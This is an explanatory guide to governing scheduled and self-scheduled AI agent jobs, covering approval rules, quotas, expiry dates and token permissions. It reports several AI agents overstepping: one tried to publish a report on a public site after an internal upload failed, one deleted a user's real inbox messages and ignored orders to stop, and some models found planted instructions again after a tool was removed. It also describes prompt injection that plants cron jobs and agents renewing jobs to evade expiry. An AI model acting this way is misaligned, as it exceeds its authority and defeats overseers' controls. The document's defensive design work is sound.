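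In the health-check case, the owner's request has a trusted label and the memory note has the label of the email's sender. The cron.add call inherits both labels. The sender isn't in *T*, so the gate blocks the job until the owner approves it.

Each approval allows one action to run once. The runtime computes a digest, a short fingerprint, from the type of action, its inputs, its details, its target and the device it will run on. The owner's approval contains this digest, an expiry time and a single-use number, and it arrives through a separate channel that the model can't write to. If the agent changes one character of the destination address, the digest no longer matches. If it tries to create the same job twice, the second attempt fails because the number has already been used. An approval to create a job also wouldn't cover emails that the job's later runs try to send, since each email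 is a new action.

Maloyan and Namiot prove that, under seven assumptions, every action the gate allows either has only trusted sources or has a valid approval from the owner. One is that every relevant read and write passes through the runtime's checks. An agent with unrestricted command-line access could violate this assumption by editing a file through a program that the runtime doesn't monitor, so they call for a sandbox that limits what such programs can reach. The proof also doesn't cover whether the owner approves wisely. An owner who sees only "create daily health check" will probably agree, so the request has to show the destination address and its source.

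The gate's effectiveness had not been measured when the paper appeared in May 2026. The decision code had been written, and five of ten planned checkpoints were connected to stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw's scheduler. The paper's 42 tests confirm that the code blocks the health-check job and allows a job with only trusted sources. The gate had not been deployed, tested against attackers who adapt to it, or measured for how much legitimate work it would block. The paper leaves those measurements to a planned study.

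The rules could block a lot of work. Once the release watcher has read the project's page, everything it does in that session carries the page's label. On a strict reading of the rules, it would need approval even to send the message that version 5.0 is out. The owner could let it run unattended by adding the project to the trusted sources. But if the runtime gives the whole page a single label, it would also trust a stranger's comment on that page.

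### Keeping outside text away from the scheduling tool

A deployer can get some of the gate's benefit by separating the run that reads outside text from the tools that create later runs. The scheduled script from the release watch already does this for the 1,008 checks. A script that extracts a version number doesn't follow instructions in the comments below that number. The script should accept only digits and full stops in the version field, because whatever it extracts goes into the next model run's prompt.

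That model run has to read the release notes to judge how version 5.0 affects the user's code, so it is exposed to outside text. It doesn't need to schedule anything or write to long-term memory, so the deployer can leave out those tools and any other permissions the job doesn't require. If the notes contain a planted instruction, the agent may still write a misleading report, but it can't use those tools to schedule another run or save the instruction to memory.

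Some evidence suggests that removing a tool works better than adding a warning. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences on nine open-weight models that had all stored a planted rule about forwarding email. With security rules added to the prompt, the attack still succeeded in 78 per cent of runs. Removing the tool that reads stored memories cut the success rate to zero for eight of the nine models. In a further test, though, three models got around the restriction by finding the attacker's instruction again in the document collection. A deployer who removes a planted job should likewise look for the page or email that led to it, because the next run that reads that source may create the job again.

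An attacker can also plant a job as a file, without persuading a model to write it. In one configuration, Claude Code keeps long-lived tasks in a file inside the project folder, and people often download such folders from strangers. Claude Code runs a saved task only in the folder where the user created it. If someone copies the file to another folder, the tasks are listed there but don't run. Claude Code also returns an error instead of scheduling a task if the file or its folder is a symlink, a pointer to another location on the disk. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for these rules, but they should keep a downloaded project from running scheduled tasks that came with it.

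Anthropic describes no such restriction for loop.md, a file that can replace a loop's default prompt. A project folder can contain this file, and Claude Code uses it when the user types /loop without a prompt. Anyone who does this in a downloaded project should read loop.md first, because its author may have chosen what every round of the loop will do.

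## Deciding which triggers need a person's approval

Taking tools away from a run limits the harm it can do, but doesn't settle whether the agent should have scheduled it. A runtime can accept any trigger that stays within fixed limits. It can also request a person's approval when the agent creates the trigger, each time the trigger fires, or only when a run is about to do something consequential. A deployer can use different rules for different jobs. The rules differ mainly in what the person knows when asked and what happens if nobody answers.

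### Four rules and where each works best

If the runtime doesn't ask anyone for approval, only the operator's limits restrict what a run can do. Anthropic's cloud service for scheduled Claude Code jobs works this way once the user has created a job. As Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described the service in April 2026, runs have no approval prompts, and the user decides in advance which code repositories, network access and connected services they can use. By default, Claude can push changes only to branches whose names start with `claude/`, which protects the main code. The user knows the limits but nothing about a particular run, and their absence doesn't delay it. This suits the release watcher's retry at 15:12 on Monday, two minutes after the failed check. The retry reads a public page, costs 8 cents and would be useless if it waited for the user to return. However, the limits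 need to be tight, and the defaults may be too loose. A new cloud job includes every service the user has connected unless the user removes some, so a job that only needs to read a web page may also be able to post in the team's chat.

Approval at creation works best when the user has just asked for the job, because they remember the request and can correct details the agent added, such as a ten-minute interval. One approval covers the whole week, although the user doesn't know what the page will contain on Thursday. If nobody answers, the runtime doesn't create the job. This is safe, but a user who closed the laptop before answering may think the agent is watching the page. Approval at creation works badly for triggers that the agent creates in unattended runs, because approval given at 18:00 comes too late for a retry planned for 15:12.

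If the runtime requests approval when a trigger fires, the person can decide based on that day's circumstances. In Anthropic's example, a user tells Claude to wait two weeks and then open a proposed code change that removes a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off). The team may still need the flag by then, and checking takes the user one click. Under the same rule, the release watcher would generate 1,008 approval requests, about a third of them at night. If nobody answers, the run has to wait or lapse. Lapsing is right for a deletion, but it defeats the purpose of a reminder.

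If the agent asks for approval during the run, it can do harmless work without interruption and stop before it pays, deletes or writes to other people. The person can then see both the proposed action and what the agent found. The release watcher's user would get no questions about the checks and one about the $200 licence. Deciding what counts as consequential is harder. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. A runtime can detect a production server much more easily than an ambiguous instruction.

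An unanswered permission request should block only the action that needs permission, and the run should still report the rest of its work. Some runtimes stop the whole run instead. According to Anthropic's *Desktop scheduled tasks*, a scheduled run on the user's own computer stalls at a permission prompt until the user finds its session and answers. Anthropic also says a run may be skipped if a previous run is still in progress, so a check that stalls on Friday evening could presumably block the weekend's checks too.

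### How much one approval covers

In a chat, an approval usually covers one action that the user can see. Approving the release watcher at creation covers 1,008 runs, all in circumstances the user hasn't seen. Suppose the user would have refused one run in a thousand, and that the runs are independent. The chance that the user would have refused at least one run this week is then 1 − 0.999^1,008, or about 64 per cent.

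Even on a routine task, an agent may do something that the person who approved the task did not have in mind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive. Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. A person who had approved "upload the report" in advance would have been thinking of the internal drive.

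For jobs on the user's computer, Anthropic recommends a trial run. The user starts the new job immediately, watches for permission prompts and chooses "always allow" for each. Later runs skip most of those prompts, and the user can revoke the saved approvals. This is better than guessing what the job will need, but prompts appear only for actions the job takes during the trial. On Monday the release watcher would find no new release, so it wouldn't try to send a message. The prompt about sending one might first appear on Thursday, and the run would then stall when there was a release to report. A better trial would also run the job against a page that already lists version 5.0.

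A deployer can limit an approval to the actions described in the request. Any other action then needs a new approval, as does any change to the prompt, schedule or destination. Single-use approvals, like those in Maloyan and Namiot's gate, never cover a second run, so the user has to respond to requests far more often.

### What an adequate request contains

Most approval requests give the user very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, reports that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, while the most informative displays are for file edits and whole plans. Users also can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

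A stored prompt has the same weakness if it refers to a file. A user who approves "Follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md" approves whatever that file contains when the job runs. The approval request should include the file's text, and the runtime should request approval again if the text changes.

An adequate request for the release watch could read as follows.

| Item | What the user sees |
|---|---|
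| Exact prompt for every run | "Read the project's releases page. If stable version 5.0 or later is out, send the user one message with the version number and a link, then delete this job. If the page does not load, stop and leave the next attempt to the next scheduled run. Do nothing else." |
| Times | Every ten minutes, day and night, starting Monday 9 November at 09:10, London time |
| End date | Monday 16 November, after the 09:00 run, or earlier if version 5.0 appears. At most 1,008 runs |
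| Permissions | Read this one page, send messages to you, delete this job. No access to your files, email or other websites, and no new jobs |
| Sources | You wrote, "Tell me when version 5.0 is out." The agent found the page through a web search and chose the interval and the end date. Strangers can post comments on the page |
| Estimated cost | 8 cents per run, or about $81 for the full week. Hourly checks would cost about $13 |
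| If you don't answer | The job will not start |

Many users would probably switch to hourly checks after reading the cost, which a request that only named the job would have left out. The line on sources separates the user's words from the agent's additions. In the health-check attack, the owner requested the job but its destination came from a stranger's email, and this line would have listed the stranger as the source of the destination.

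The runtime should fill in every line of the approval request from its own records. A model that has followed a planted instruction may also describe the resulting job misleadingly, so the user needs to see the stored prompt itself, not the model's summary. Some runtimes would have to store more information to do this. In April 2026, OpenClaw listed job fields for the schedule, the prompt and the delivery address, but none for an end date, the sources or the expected cost.

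### Whether people read what they approve

A detailed request is useless if people click "yes" without reading it, and there is good evidence that they often do. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, though nearly all of those requests may deserve approval. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

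Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a stake in the comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, the gap is too large for the test setting alone to explain.

An earlier Anthropic study examined millions of interactions with its models. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20 per cent of the time, and that this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Part of the rise may reflect users changing a default they disliked, which was to ask about each action, according to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust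 in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. That is sensible in a chat, but it doesn't help with a run at 5:40 on Saturday, when nobody is watching.

Independent surveys have found similar results. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved without close review more often than those who had not (70 against 43 per cent), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents.

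In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent believed they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, who probably overstate their care if anything.

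People might read approval requests if they received fewer of them and each one mattered. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably requests for changes and not security decisions, but they still suggest that people read plans. A request to create a scheduled job is more like a plan than a single command.

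In the same experiment, however, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) more directly tested the idea of fewer requests. 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, for example by buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

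| How the participants gave permission | Requests per person | Unrequested actions they approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18 | 40% |
| Answered only the requests that a model passed on to them | 10 | 46% |
| Set standing rules first, then answered what the rules left open | 10.9 on average | 67% |

The model sent participants all seven unrequested actions for approval and only three others. These requests were fewer and better chosen, but participants were no more likely to refuse them. The people who set standing rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time, which postponed the decision. They then approved most of the requests they received.

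Yan's study has limits. Eighteen requests in about 11 minutes may not tire anyone, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve. Users might also welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to confirm a flight. Yan recruited part of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. Still, the results give a deployer no reason to expect that cutting the number of requests will be enough.

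None of these studies looked at approval of scheduled jobs specifically. Asking for approval when a job is created is likely to catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong interval, because the user has just asked for the job and wants it to work. It is much less reliable against a planted job that looks ordinary. If a single careless approval could cause serious harm, the deployer should prevent the run from taking that action rather than rely on the user to refuse it.

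### Why the runtime has to enforce the rule

A deployer could write "ask before scheduling anything" in the agent's standing instructions, and the model would probably comply most of the time. But in a case Yan recounts, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, found the same weakness in OpenClaw's code as of March 2026. The user writes limits on the agent's behaviour in a file named SOUL.md, and the runtime adds them to the model's instructions at every call. These limits work only if the model interprets and follows them correctly, and a planted instruction may cause it not to. Ge calls for fixed permission checks when the runtime carries out a tool request. Such a check would make the runtime refuse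 a cron.add call that had no recorded approval, whatever had led the model to make it. Ge rates OpenClaw as having no such checks. That seems too harsh at least for the April version that Maloyan and Namiot examined, because its code reserved the cron tool for the owner.

Ge also proposes that a second model compare each risky tool call with the original task. In tests, such judges caught 93 to 98.5 per cent of malicious calls that came from planted instructions or poisoned documents, but they also blocked legitimate calls. If one call in a hundred were malicious, only 22.7 per cent of the calls blocked by the best locally run judge would be real attacks. People asked to review every blocked call would see more than three false alarms for each real attack, and would soon go back to clicking "yes" out of habit.

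A check in code can also fail if it relies on an incomplete list. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a high-severity fault of this kind. OpenClaw's agent could change the runtime's settings through a tool, except for those on a hand-maintained list. As OpenClaw gained new settings, not all of the sensitive ones were added to the list. A model under an attacker's influence could then change how the runtime executed commands, where it forwarded credentials and the operator's policies. The changes persisted after a restart. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with one of the few settings the agent may change, and the runtime now rejects changes to any others.

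The runtime should list the scheduling calls that need no approval and hold all others until a person approves them. OpenClaw's agent, for example, can change an existing job with cron.update. If the rule covered only cron.add, the agent could get approval for a daily check and then change the interval to one minute without asking again. The agent must also be unable to change the settings that contain the approval rule, because it could otherwise turn the rule off.

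Anthropic closes part of this gap for jobs on the user's computer. A job can change its own schedule or prompt through the scheduling tool only if the user started the run by hand and approves each call. The prompt is also stored in an ordinary text file, and edits to that file take effect at the next run, so a run that can write to the file could presumably change its future instructions without using the tool. A runtime can prevent this by comparing the prompt with the approved version before each run.

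### Irreversible actions in Claude Code's loops

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in maintenance prompt, which applies when a user types /loop and nothing else, allows irreversible actions, such as pushing code or deleting, only when they continue something the transcript has already authorised. If a user writes "Fix the failing tests and push" in the morning, the loop may push another fix for those tests at noon, but it may not push an unrelated clean-up. This is a sensible way to handle a user's absence because it relies on permission the user has already given.

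The rule is an instruction to the model rather than a check in code, because the model has to judge whether the noon push continues the morning's request. The transcript also contains text from web pages and review comments, and one of those comments might claim that the user has agreed. The rule is part of the default prompt, so it doesn't apply when a user replaces that prompt by typing "/loop check the releases page" or by using a loop.md file.

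In either case, a loop inherits the session's permission settings, according to Anthropic's *Web scheduled tasks*. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so a model now checks most loops' actions in the user's place. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and an unattended loop has to wait. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

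### Choosing a rule for each job

Whether a trigger needs approval depends on whether anyone can undo its effects, who else they affect, how often the job runs and where the request came from. Making an action reversible is often better than asking a person to approve it. A nightly clean-up that moves files to a holding folder for 30 days needs far less supervision than one that deletes them. Where the table calls for approval, the runtime should treat no reply as a refusal, and the run should report what it left undone.

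| Job | Reversible? | Who is affected | Recurrence | Origin of the request | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry a failed page check | Yes | The user | Once | The agent | No approval, within limits on number and cost |
| Remind the user at 17:00 | Yes | The user | Once | The user | No approval, but the agent shows what it stored |
| Watch for version 5.0 | Yes | The user | Repeated | The user | Approval at creation |
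| Start a new monitoring job | Yes | The user | Repeated | The agent | Approval at creation |
| Remove a feature flag in two weeks | With some effort | The product's users | Once | The user | Approval at firing |
| Send customers a weekly update | No | Other people | Repeated | The user | Approval at creation if the wording and recipients are fixed; otherwise approval of each message |
| Send colleagues a regular report, as an email suggested | No | Other people | Repeated | Outside text | Approval at creation with the source shown, then approval of each message |
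| Buy the $200 licence | Perhaps not | The user | Once | The user | Approval of the payment, at the price on that day |
| Delete old files every night | No | The user or the team | Repeated | Anyone | Approval of each deletion |

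## Setting expiry dates and quotas

An expiry date sets when the user's approval of the release watch lapses, and quotas limit how much the agent may do or use before then. Both are set in advance and don't depend on the model's judgement, so they still apply if the agent has misread the request, provided the agent can't change them.

### Six quantities to limit

| Quantity | Failure it stops | Failure it misses |
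|---|---|---|
| Triggers live at one time | An agent that keeps adding jobs | One job that fires every minute; a chain in which each trigger replaces the last |
| Firing rate | Bursts of retries; a check set far too often | A slow job that nobody cancels |
| Total firings | A forgotten job; a long chain | A few very expensive runs |
| Tokens or money | A large bill, whatever the cause | Harm that costs little, such as one email to the wrong person |
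| Chain depth | Retries that schedule more retries | A recurring job, whose runs all belong to generation 0; branching within the permitted depth |
| Calendar life | A forgotten job | Heavy use before the date; a job that the agent recreates |

A spending limit is the only limit that covers every cause of a large bill, but it does little to stop cheap runs. An end date would have stopped the two OpenClaw agents that kept answering each other for nine days, but a one-dollar budget would not have.

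Limits on branching are also insufficient on their own, because a chain in which each run starts only one other can continue indefinitely. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that runs agents on code repositories, by default lets one run start only one further workflow. According to GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls*, this maximum "ensures linear progression". The chain still needs a limit on time or on total runs.

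### Limits in products and research systems

Makers change these limits often, so deployers should check the current ones. When Claude Code's scheduled tasks launched in March 2026, The Decoder reported that recurring tasks deleted themselves after three days. Anthropic now deletes them after seven days and still limits each session to 50 tasks. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI launches Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT* gave a single limit of 10 active tasks for the beta version. OpenAI now sets the limit by plan, and Plus subscribers get five.

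Two research systems limit self-scheduled runs differently. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a runtime for an agent that runs continuously and can schedule its own work sessions. The runtime sets hourly limits on how many runs the agent may start without a person and how many tokens those runs may use. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime from researchers at Amazon in which each trigger has its own budget of wake-ups. These triggers, called "vigils", are conditions that the runtime checks while the agent sleeps, such as the arrival of a message or the end of a build.

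| System | Date | Limits | Earlier value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tasks in a session | November 2026 | 50 tasks per session; each at most once a minute; recurring tasks expire after seven days | Three-day expiry in March 2026 | Anthropic, The Decoder |
| Claude Code, tasks on the user's computer | November 2026 | At most hourly if the user fills in the form; Claude can set shorter intervals | – | Anthropic |
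| Claude Code, cloud tasks | November 2026 | At most hourly; one-off runs count towards the same hourly limit | – | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT, timed tasks | November 2026 | 3 active tasks on Free and Go, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, 15 on Pro and Enterprise; hourly on eligible paid plans, daily on Free | 10 active tasks in the beta | OpenAI, Weights & Biases |
| ChatGPT, tasks started by an event | November 2026 | 30 runs an hour and 720 a day, across all of a user's event-triggered tasks | – | OpenAI |
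| GitHub Agentic Workflows | May 2026 | 20 minutes for the agent's step; one further workflow per run; optional stop date | – | GitHub |
| Springdrift | March 2026 | 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour; delegation at most three levels deep | – | Brady |
| L3M | September 2026 | 16 vigils armed by the model, each with its own budget of wake-ups; optional limit on model calls | – | Eisenach and colleagues |

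Some of these limits restrict less than they seem to. ChatGPT allows 30 event-triggered runs an hour, which is at most 720 a day, so its daily limit of 720 adds almost nothing. On the user's own computer, Anthropic's form rejects any schedule more frequent than hourly, but Claude can schedule tests every 30 minutes if the user asks. The limit therefore restricts the user but not the agent, which is backwards if the aim is to stop agents from checking too often. A runtime should enforce the limit where it stores the job, so that it applies regardless of who makes the request.

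Springdrift's hourly limits stop bursts but not slow waste. At $4 per million tokens, 500,000 tokens an hour costs $336 a week, or about $17,500 a year. The release watcher uses 120,000 tokens an hour, so a forgotten watch would never reach either limit. During Monday's outage, the chains of retries would use up the 20 cycles within about 20 minutes. Springdrift would then skip jobs until the hourly window moved on, so the agent would miss regular checks and perhaps unrelated jobs. L3M's separate budgets avoid this because one busy vigil can't use up another's wake-ups.

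### What 50 tasks could do in a week

Claude Code allows 50 tasks per session, and each can run at most once a minute for up to seven days. In theory, a session could reach 504,000 runs (50 × 60 × 24 × 7), which would cost $40,320 at the release watcher's 8 cents per run.

Scheduled prompts run only between turns, so all 50 tasks in a session have to wait for the same agent. If a task comes due several times while Claude is busy, it runs only once when Claude becomes idle. If each turn lasts a minute, the session can complete at most 10,080 turns in a week, at a cost of $806. A single task set to run every minute would already fill that time, and the other 49 would only make each task wait longer.

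That ceiling depends on how long a turn takes. If each turn took ten seconds, the session could complete 60,480 runs and cost $4,838. The bill would be the same for 10,080 one-minute turns if each sent 120,000 tokens instead of 20,000. That size is realistic because all the tasks add to one conversation. A user with five sessions open could spend five times as much.

A limit on the number of tasks and an expiry date therefore don't cap the cost. To cap it, a runtime has to limit tokens or spending directly, or limit both the number of runs and the tokens each run may use.

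### Renewing a job before it expires

Anthropic says the seven-day expiry limits how long a forgotten loop can run. It also advises anyone who needs a longer task to "cancel and recreate it before it expires". Claude has the tools to do both, so on the sixth day a run of the release watcher could delete its own job and create an identical one, starting a new seven-day period.

An agent that replaced its scheduled job with a new one every six days would get through a year with 61 jobs, none older than six days and only one live at a time. Together, these jobs would cost as much as the forgotten job that the expiry date is meant to prevent.

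An agent could renew an expiring job without malfunctioning. If the stored prompt reads "Watch until version 5.0 is out" and the project delays the release by eight months, renewing the job is a fair reading of the request. A planted job could renew itself in the same way. One-shot reminders are an even simpler way around the expiry, because Anthropic applies it only to recurring tasks and self-paced loops, and each reminder's run can set the next reminder.

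GitHub's workflows have a partial remedy, a `stop-after` setting that prevents new runs after a deadline. GitHub's *Ephemerals* explains that the time is counted from when the user compiles the workflow to prepare it to run. Compiling it again doesn't move the deadline unless the user adds the option `--refresh-stop-time`, so an ordinary edit can't extend the deadline by accident. An agent with full command-line access could add the option too, but GitHub gives agents read-only permissions, which should keep a scheduled run from extending its own deadline.

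GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about when the time limit starts. *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a 48-hour limit that starts at the trigger. If each new trigger restarted the limit, the series of runs might never end. A deployer can check by setting a short deadline and seeing whether runs continue after it passes.

### One budget for the whole lineage

The renewal gap exists because each expiry date applies to only one job. A runtime can close the gap by setting a single end date and a shared budget for all triggers that descend from the user's request.

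L3M does this for money-like units, though between agents and not between scheduled runs. Each agent has an amount of "fuel", counted in model calls. An agent that starts another agent has to lend it some of its own fuel, and the runtime refuses a loan larger than what the lender has left. If an agent with a limit of *p* lends *c*₁ to *c*ₙ and keeps *a*, then

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ + *a* ≤ *p*.

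An agent that lends fuel to the agents it starts can't increase the total amount of fuel, however many it starts. Eisenach and colleagues prove this for one batch of loans, and note that a proof for a whole run would also have to cover later loans, returns and updates. The gap matters for scheduling because if a lender got back the full loan after the borrower had spent part of it, it could lend the same fuel again every day. Their experiments test how agents perform on coding tasks and don't test the budgets. They also warn that without a fuel limit, only the provider's bill limits a session.

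A scheduler could apply the method to triggers as follows.

1. When the user approves the first job, the runtime stores an end date, a number of runs and a token budget for the lineage.
2. When a run creates a trigger, the runtime takes the lineage from its own record of that run and not from anything the model writes.
3. It refuses a trigger that would fire after the end date or needs more runs than remain. Refusing is better than quietly shortening the job, because the agent can then tell the user that the watch won't continue.
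4. Before each run, it sets aside the most tokens that run may use, and afterwards it returns what is left over.
5. When someone deletes a trigger, its unused runs go back to the lineage. The used ones stay used.

Step 4 keeps runs from exceeding the budget. Suppose each run uses 120,000 tokens and the hourly budget is 500,000. After four runs the total is 480,000, so a scheduler that only checks whether any budget remains will start a fifth run and end the hour at 600,000.

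The release watch could have a quota of 1,200 runs, or $96 at 8 cents each, and an end date of Monday 16 November, after the 09:00 check. In an ordinary week with few retries, it needs about 1,028 runs, which is within the quota. If version 5.0 isn't out by Sunday and a run recreates the job, the new job inherits Monday's end date and the remaining runs, so the agent gets no extra time or runs by renewing it.

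Monday's six-hour outage is a harder test. The watch has made 36 checks by 15:00. From 15:10, the chains of retries share the budget of 1,200 runs with the regular checks, and the last run is used at 18:40. The budget has kept the cost to $96, but the watch ends on its first evening, so the user won't hear about Thursday's release.

The runtime can prevent this by reserving 1,008 runs for the regular checks and limiting retries to the other 192. The retries would run out at 16:34, but the regular checks would continue all week. A limit of two live triggers would work better. Only one retry could be pending alongside the recurring check, so the outage would produce a single chain of 180 retries instead of 36 chains.

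An inherited end date can also block useful work. If version 5.0 appears on Sunday, the agent might email the user and try to set a reminder to look for a reply three days later. The lineage ends on Monday, so the runtime rejects the reminder. A deployer can allow for this by adding a few days after the main end date when the agent may finish open tasks but not start new checks.

The method fails when the runtime cannot trace a run's lineage, which can happen when one run triggers another through a checklist file or an email. A spending limit on the whole account is needed to restrict those runs.

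### Monitoring that stops unnoticed

A job with a short expiry date may end while the user still needs it. The release watcher sends nothing until there is news, so the user can't tell a working watch from an expired one. Under Claude Code's original three-day limit, a watch that started on Monday morning would have ended on Thursday morning, perhaps hours before the release. Missing a release is an inconvenience, but if the job was watching for failed backups, the user might discover that it had expired only when they needed a backup.

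A lifetime measured in calendar time also includes periods when nothing runs. A Claude Code task fires only while its session is open, but its seven-day limit keeps counting down when the user closes the laptop for the weekend. A task can expire before its first run. GitHub's example of `stop-after` is a workflow that runs every Monday and stops 25 hours after compilation, so it never runs if the user compiles it on a Wednesday.

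The runtime, rather than the agent, should warn the user before the end date and let a person renew the job, since a faulty agent may not send the warning. A warning for the release watch could go out on Sunday morning and give the number of checks so far, the amount spent, the last version found and the price of another week. If nobody replies, the watch ends on Monday with a message that version 5.0 had not appeared. For a job such as backup monitoring, the runtime could reduce the checks to one a day and notify a second person instead of ending the job.

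People who receive many renewal requests tend to approve them without reading. Ten jobs that expire every seven days produce about 520 requests a year, while a 90-day expiry period cuts that to about 40. A job that costs little to run and only reads a page can safely have the longer period. A job that sends messages or spends money should come up for renewal sooner.

Some products pause jobs when the user seems to have lost interest. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, ChatGPT's tasks began to pause automatically in June 2026 if the user went inactive. OpenAI now says that "inactive tasks may pause", but doesn't define inactivity. Pausing is gentler than deletion because the user can resume the task from the Scheduled page. It also saves the plan's allowance, which a ChatGPT task uses up even when it finds nothing to report.

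Pausing a job when its user is inactive works well for a daily summary that nobody has opened for a month, but badly for a monitor like the release watch. A quiet monitor gives its user no reason to open it, and many people set one up because they will be away. A runtime that pauses inactive jobs should count only a person's actions as activity, because otherwise the agent's own runs would prevent a forgotten job from ever being paused.

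### Choosing the numbers

A deployer can work through the limits in this order. The figures are for the release watch.

1. Set the end date by asking when the answer will stop being useful. If the project has announced a release date, a few days after that date is enough.
2. Choose the longest interval the user can accept. If an hour's delay does no harm, hourly checks cost a sixth as much.
3. Divide the job's life by its interval to get the planned number of runs, and reserve those runs for the regular schedule. Add a separate allowance for retries, perhaps a fifth as many.
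4. Measure the tokens in a trial that includes the most demanding kind of run, which here is one that finds version 5.0. Set the maximum per run at about twice that figure, and add a time limit for a run that never finishes.
5. Multiply the permitted runs by their normal cost to get the lineage's budget, here $96. Have the runtime warn the user if spending so far suggests that the budget will run out before the end date.
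6. Allow only as many live triggers as the job needs. The release watch needs its recurring check and one pending retry.
7. Set a daily limit for the whole account, at an amount the deployer could bear to lose in one night.
8. Decide what happens when the job reaches each limit. A retry can simply lapse, but the end of the watch should produce a message to a person.
9. Compare the limits with the logs after the first week. GitHub recommends starting with conservative limits, looking for runs that the limits cancelled and raising the numbers as needed. If ordinary work keeps reaching a limit, the deployer should first check whether the job is doing more than the user asked for.

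## Deciding which permissions a later run carries

Quotas limit how much the release watcher does, but not whose access it uses. So far it hasn't needed anyone's access, because the releases page is public. Suppose the user is a member of the project and also wants the watcher to judge how close version 5.0 is by reading the project's build logs, which record each attempt to compile and test the software. Reading the logs requires a login. The user's own account can read them, but it can also change the code and publish releases.

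Most online services handle such access with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user signs in to an authorization server and agrees to a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read build logs". The server then gives the program an access token, a string that the program sends with each request. Access tokens usually expire within minutes or hours, because anyone who steals one can normally use it. The server may also issue a refresh token, which lasts much longer and which the program can use only to get new access tokens.

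*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains that OAuth had to let a program keep its access after the user went offline, so OAuth can support scheduled work. But a scope sets only an upper limit on what a program can do. A program with the scope "publish releases" should be able to publish only while its user has the right to.

At 18:05 on Friday, an administrator removes the user from the project. When the watcher starts its 5:40 run on Saturday, it could carry the user's permissions from Monday, the user's current permissions, or an identity of its own.

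### Storing the user's token

The simplest design saves the user's token with the job:

1. On Monday, the user signs in and agrees to the scopes, and the runtime saves the token it receives.
2. At 5:40 on Saturday, the runtime reads the token from storage and sends it to the project's server with a request for the logs.
3. The server checks the token and answers as if the user had made the request.

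A one-hour access token would stop working on Monday morning. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that long tasks can run past the expiry of their access tokens. Deployers may then save a refresh token, or an API key that works until somebody cancels it. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that unmodified OAuth pushes agents into either replaying the user's token or using broad, permanent keys. If the agent replays the user's token, the server's records can't show which of them read the logs.

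The 5:40 run fails if the server looks up the user in the current member list at every request. If the server instead relies on rights recorded in the token, that run and later ones succeed until the token expires. A token valid for the whole week would allow 378 more checks after the user's removal, while a one-hour token would allow at most six.

If a user's role changes after they schedule a job, the job may run with rights they have since lost or didn't yet have. The token may preserve a role the user no longer has. If the server checks current rights instead, a promotion can give the job powers the user didn't have when scheduling it, provided the token's scopes are broad enough. Revoking consent normally stops the refresh token from producing new access tokens, but it doesn't affect a separate API key, and access tokens already issued may work until they expire.

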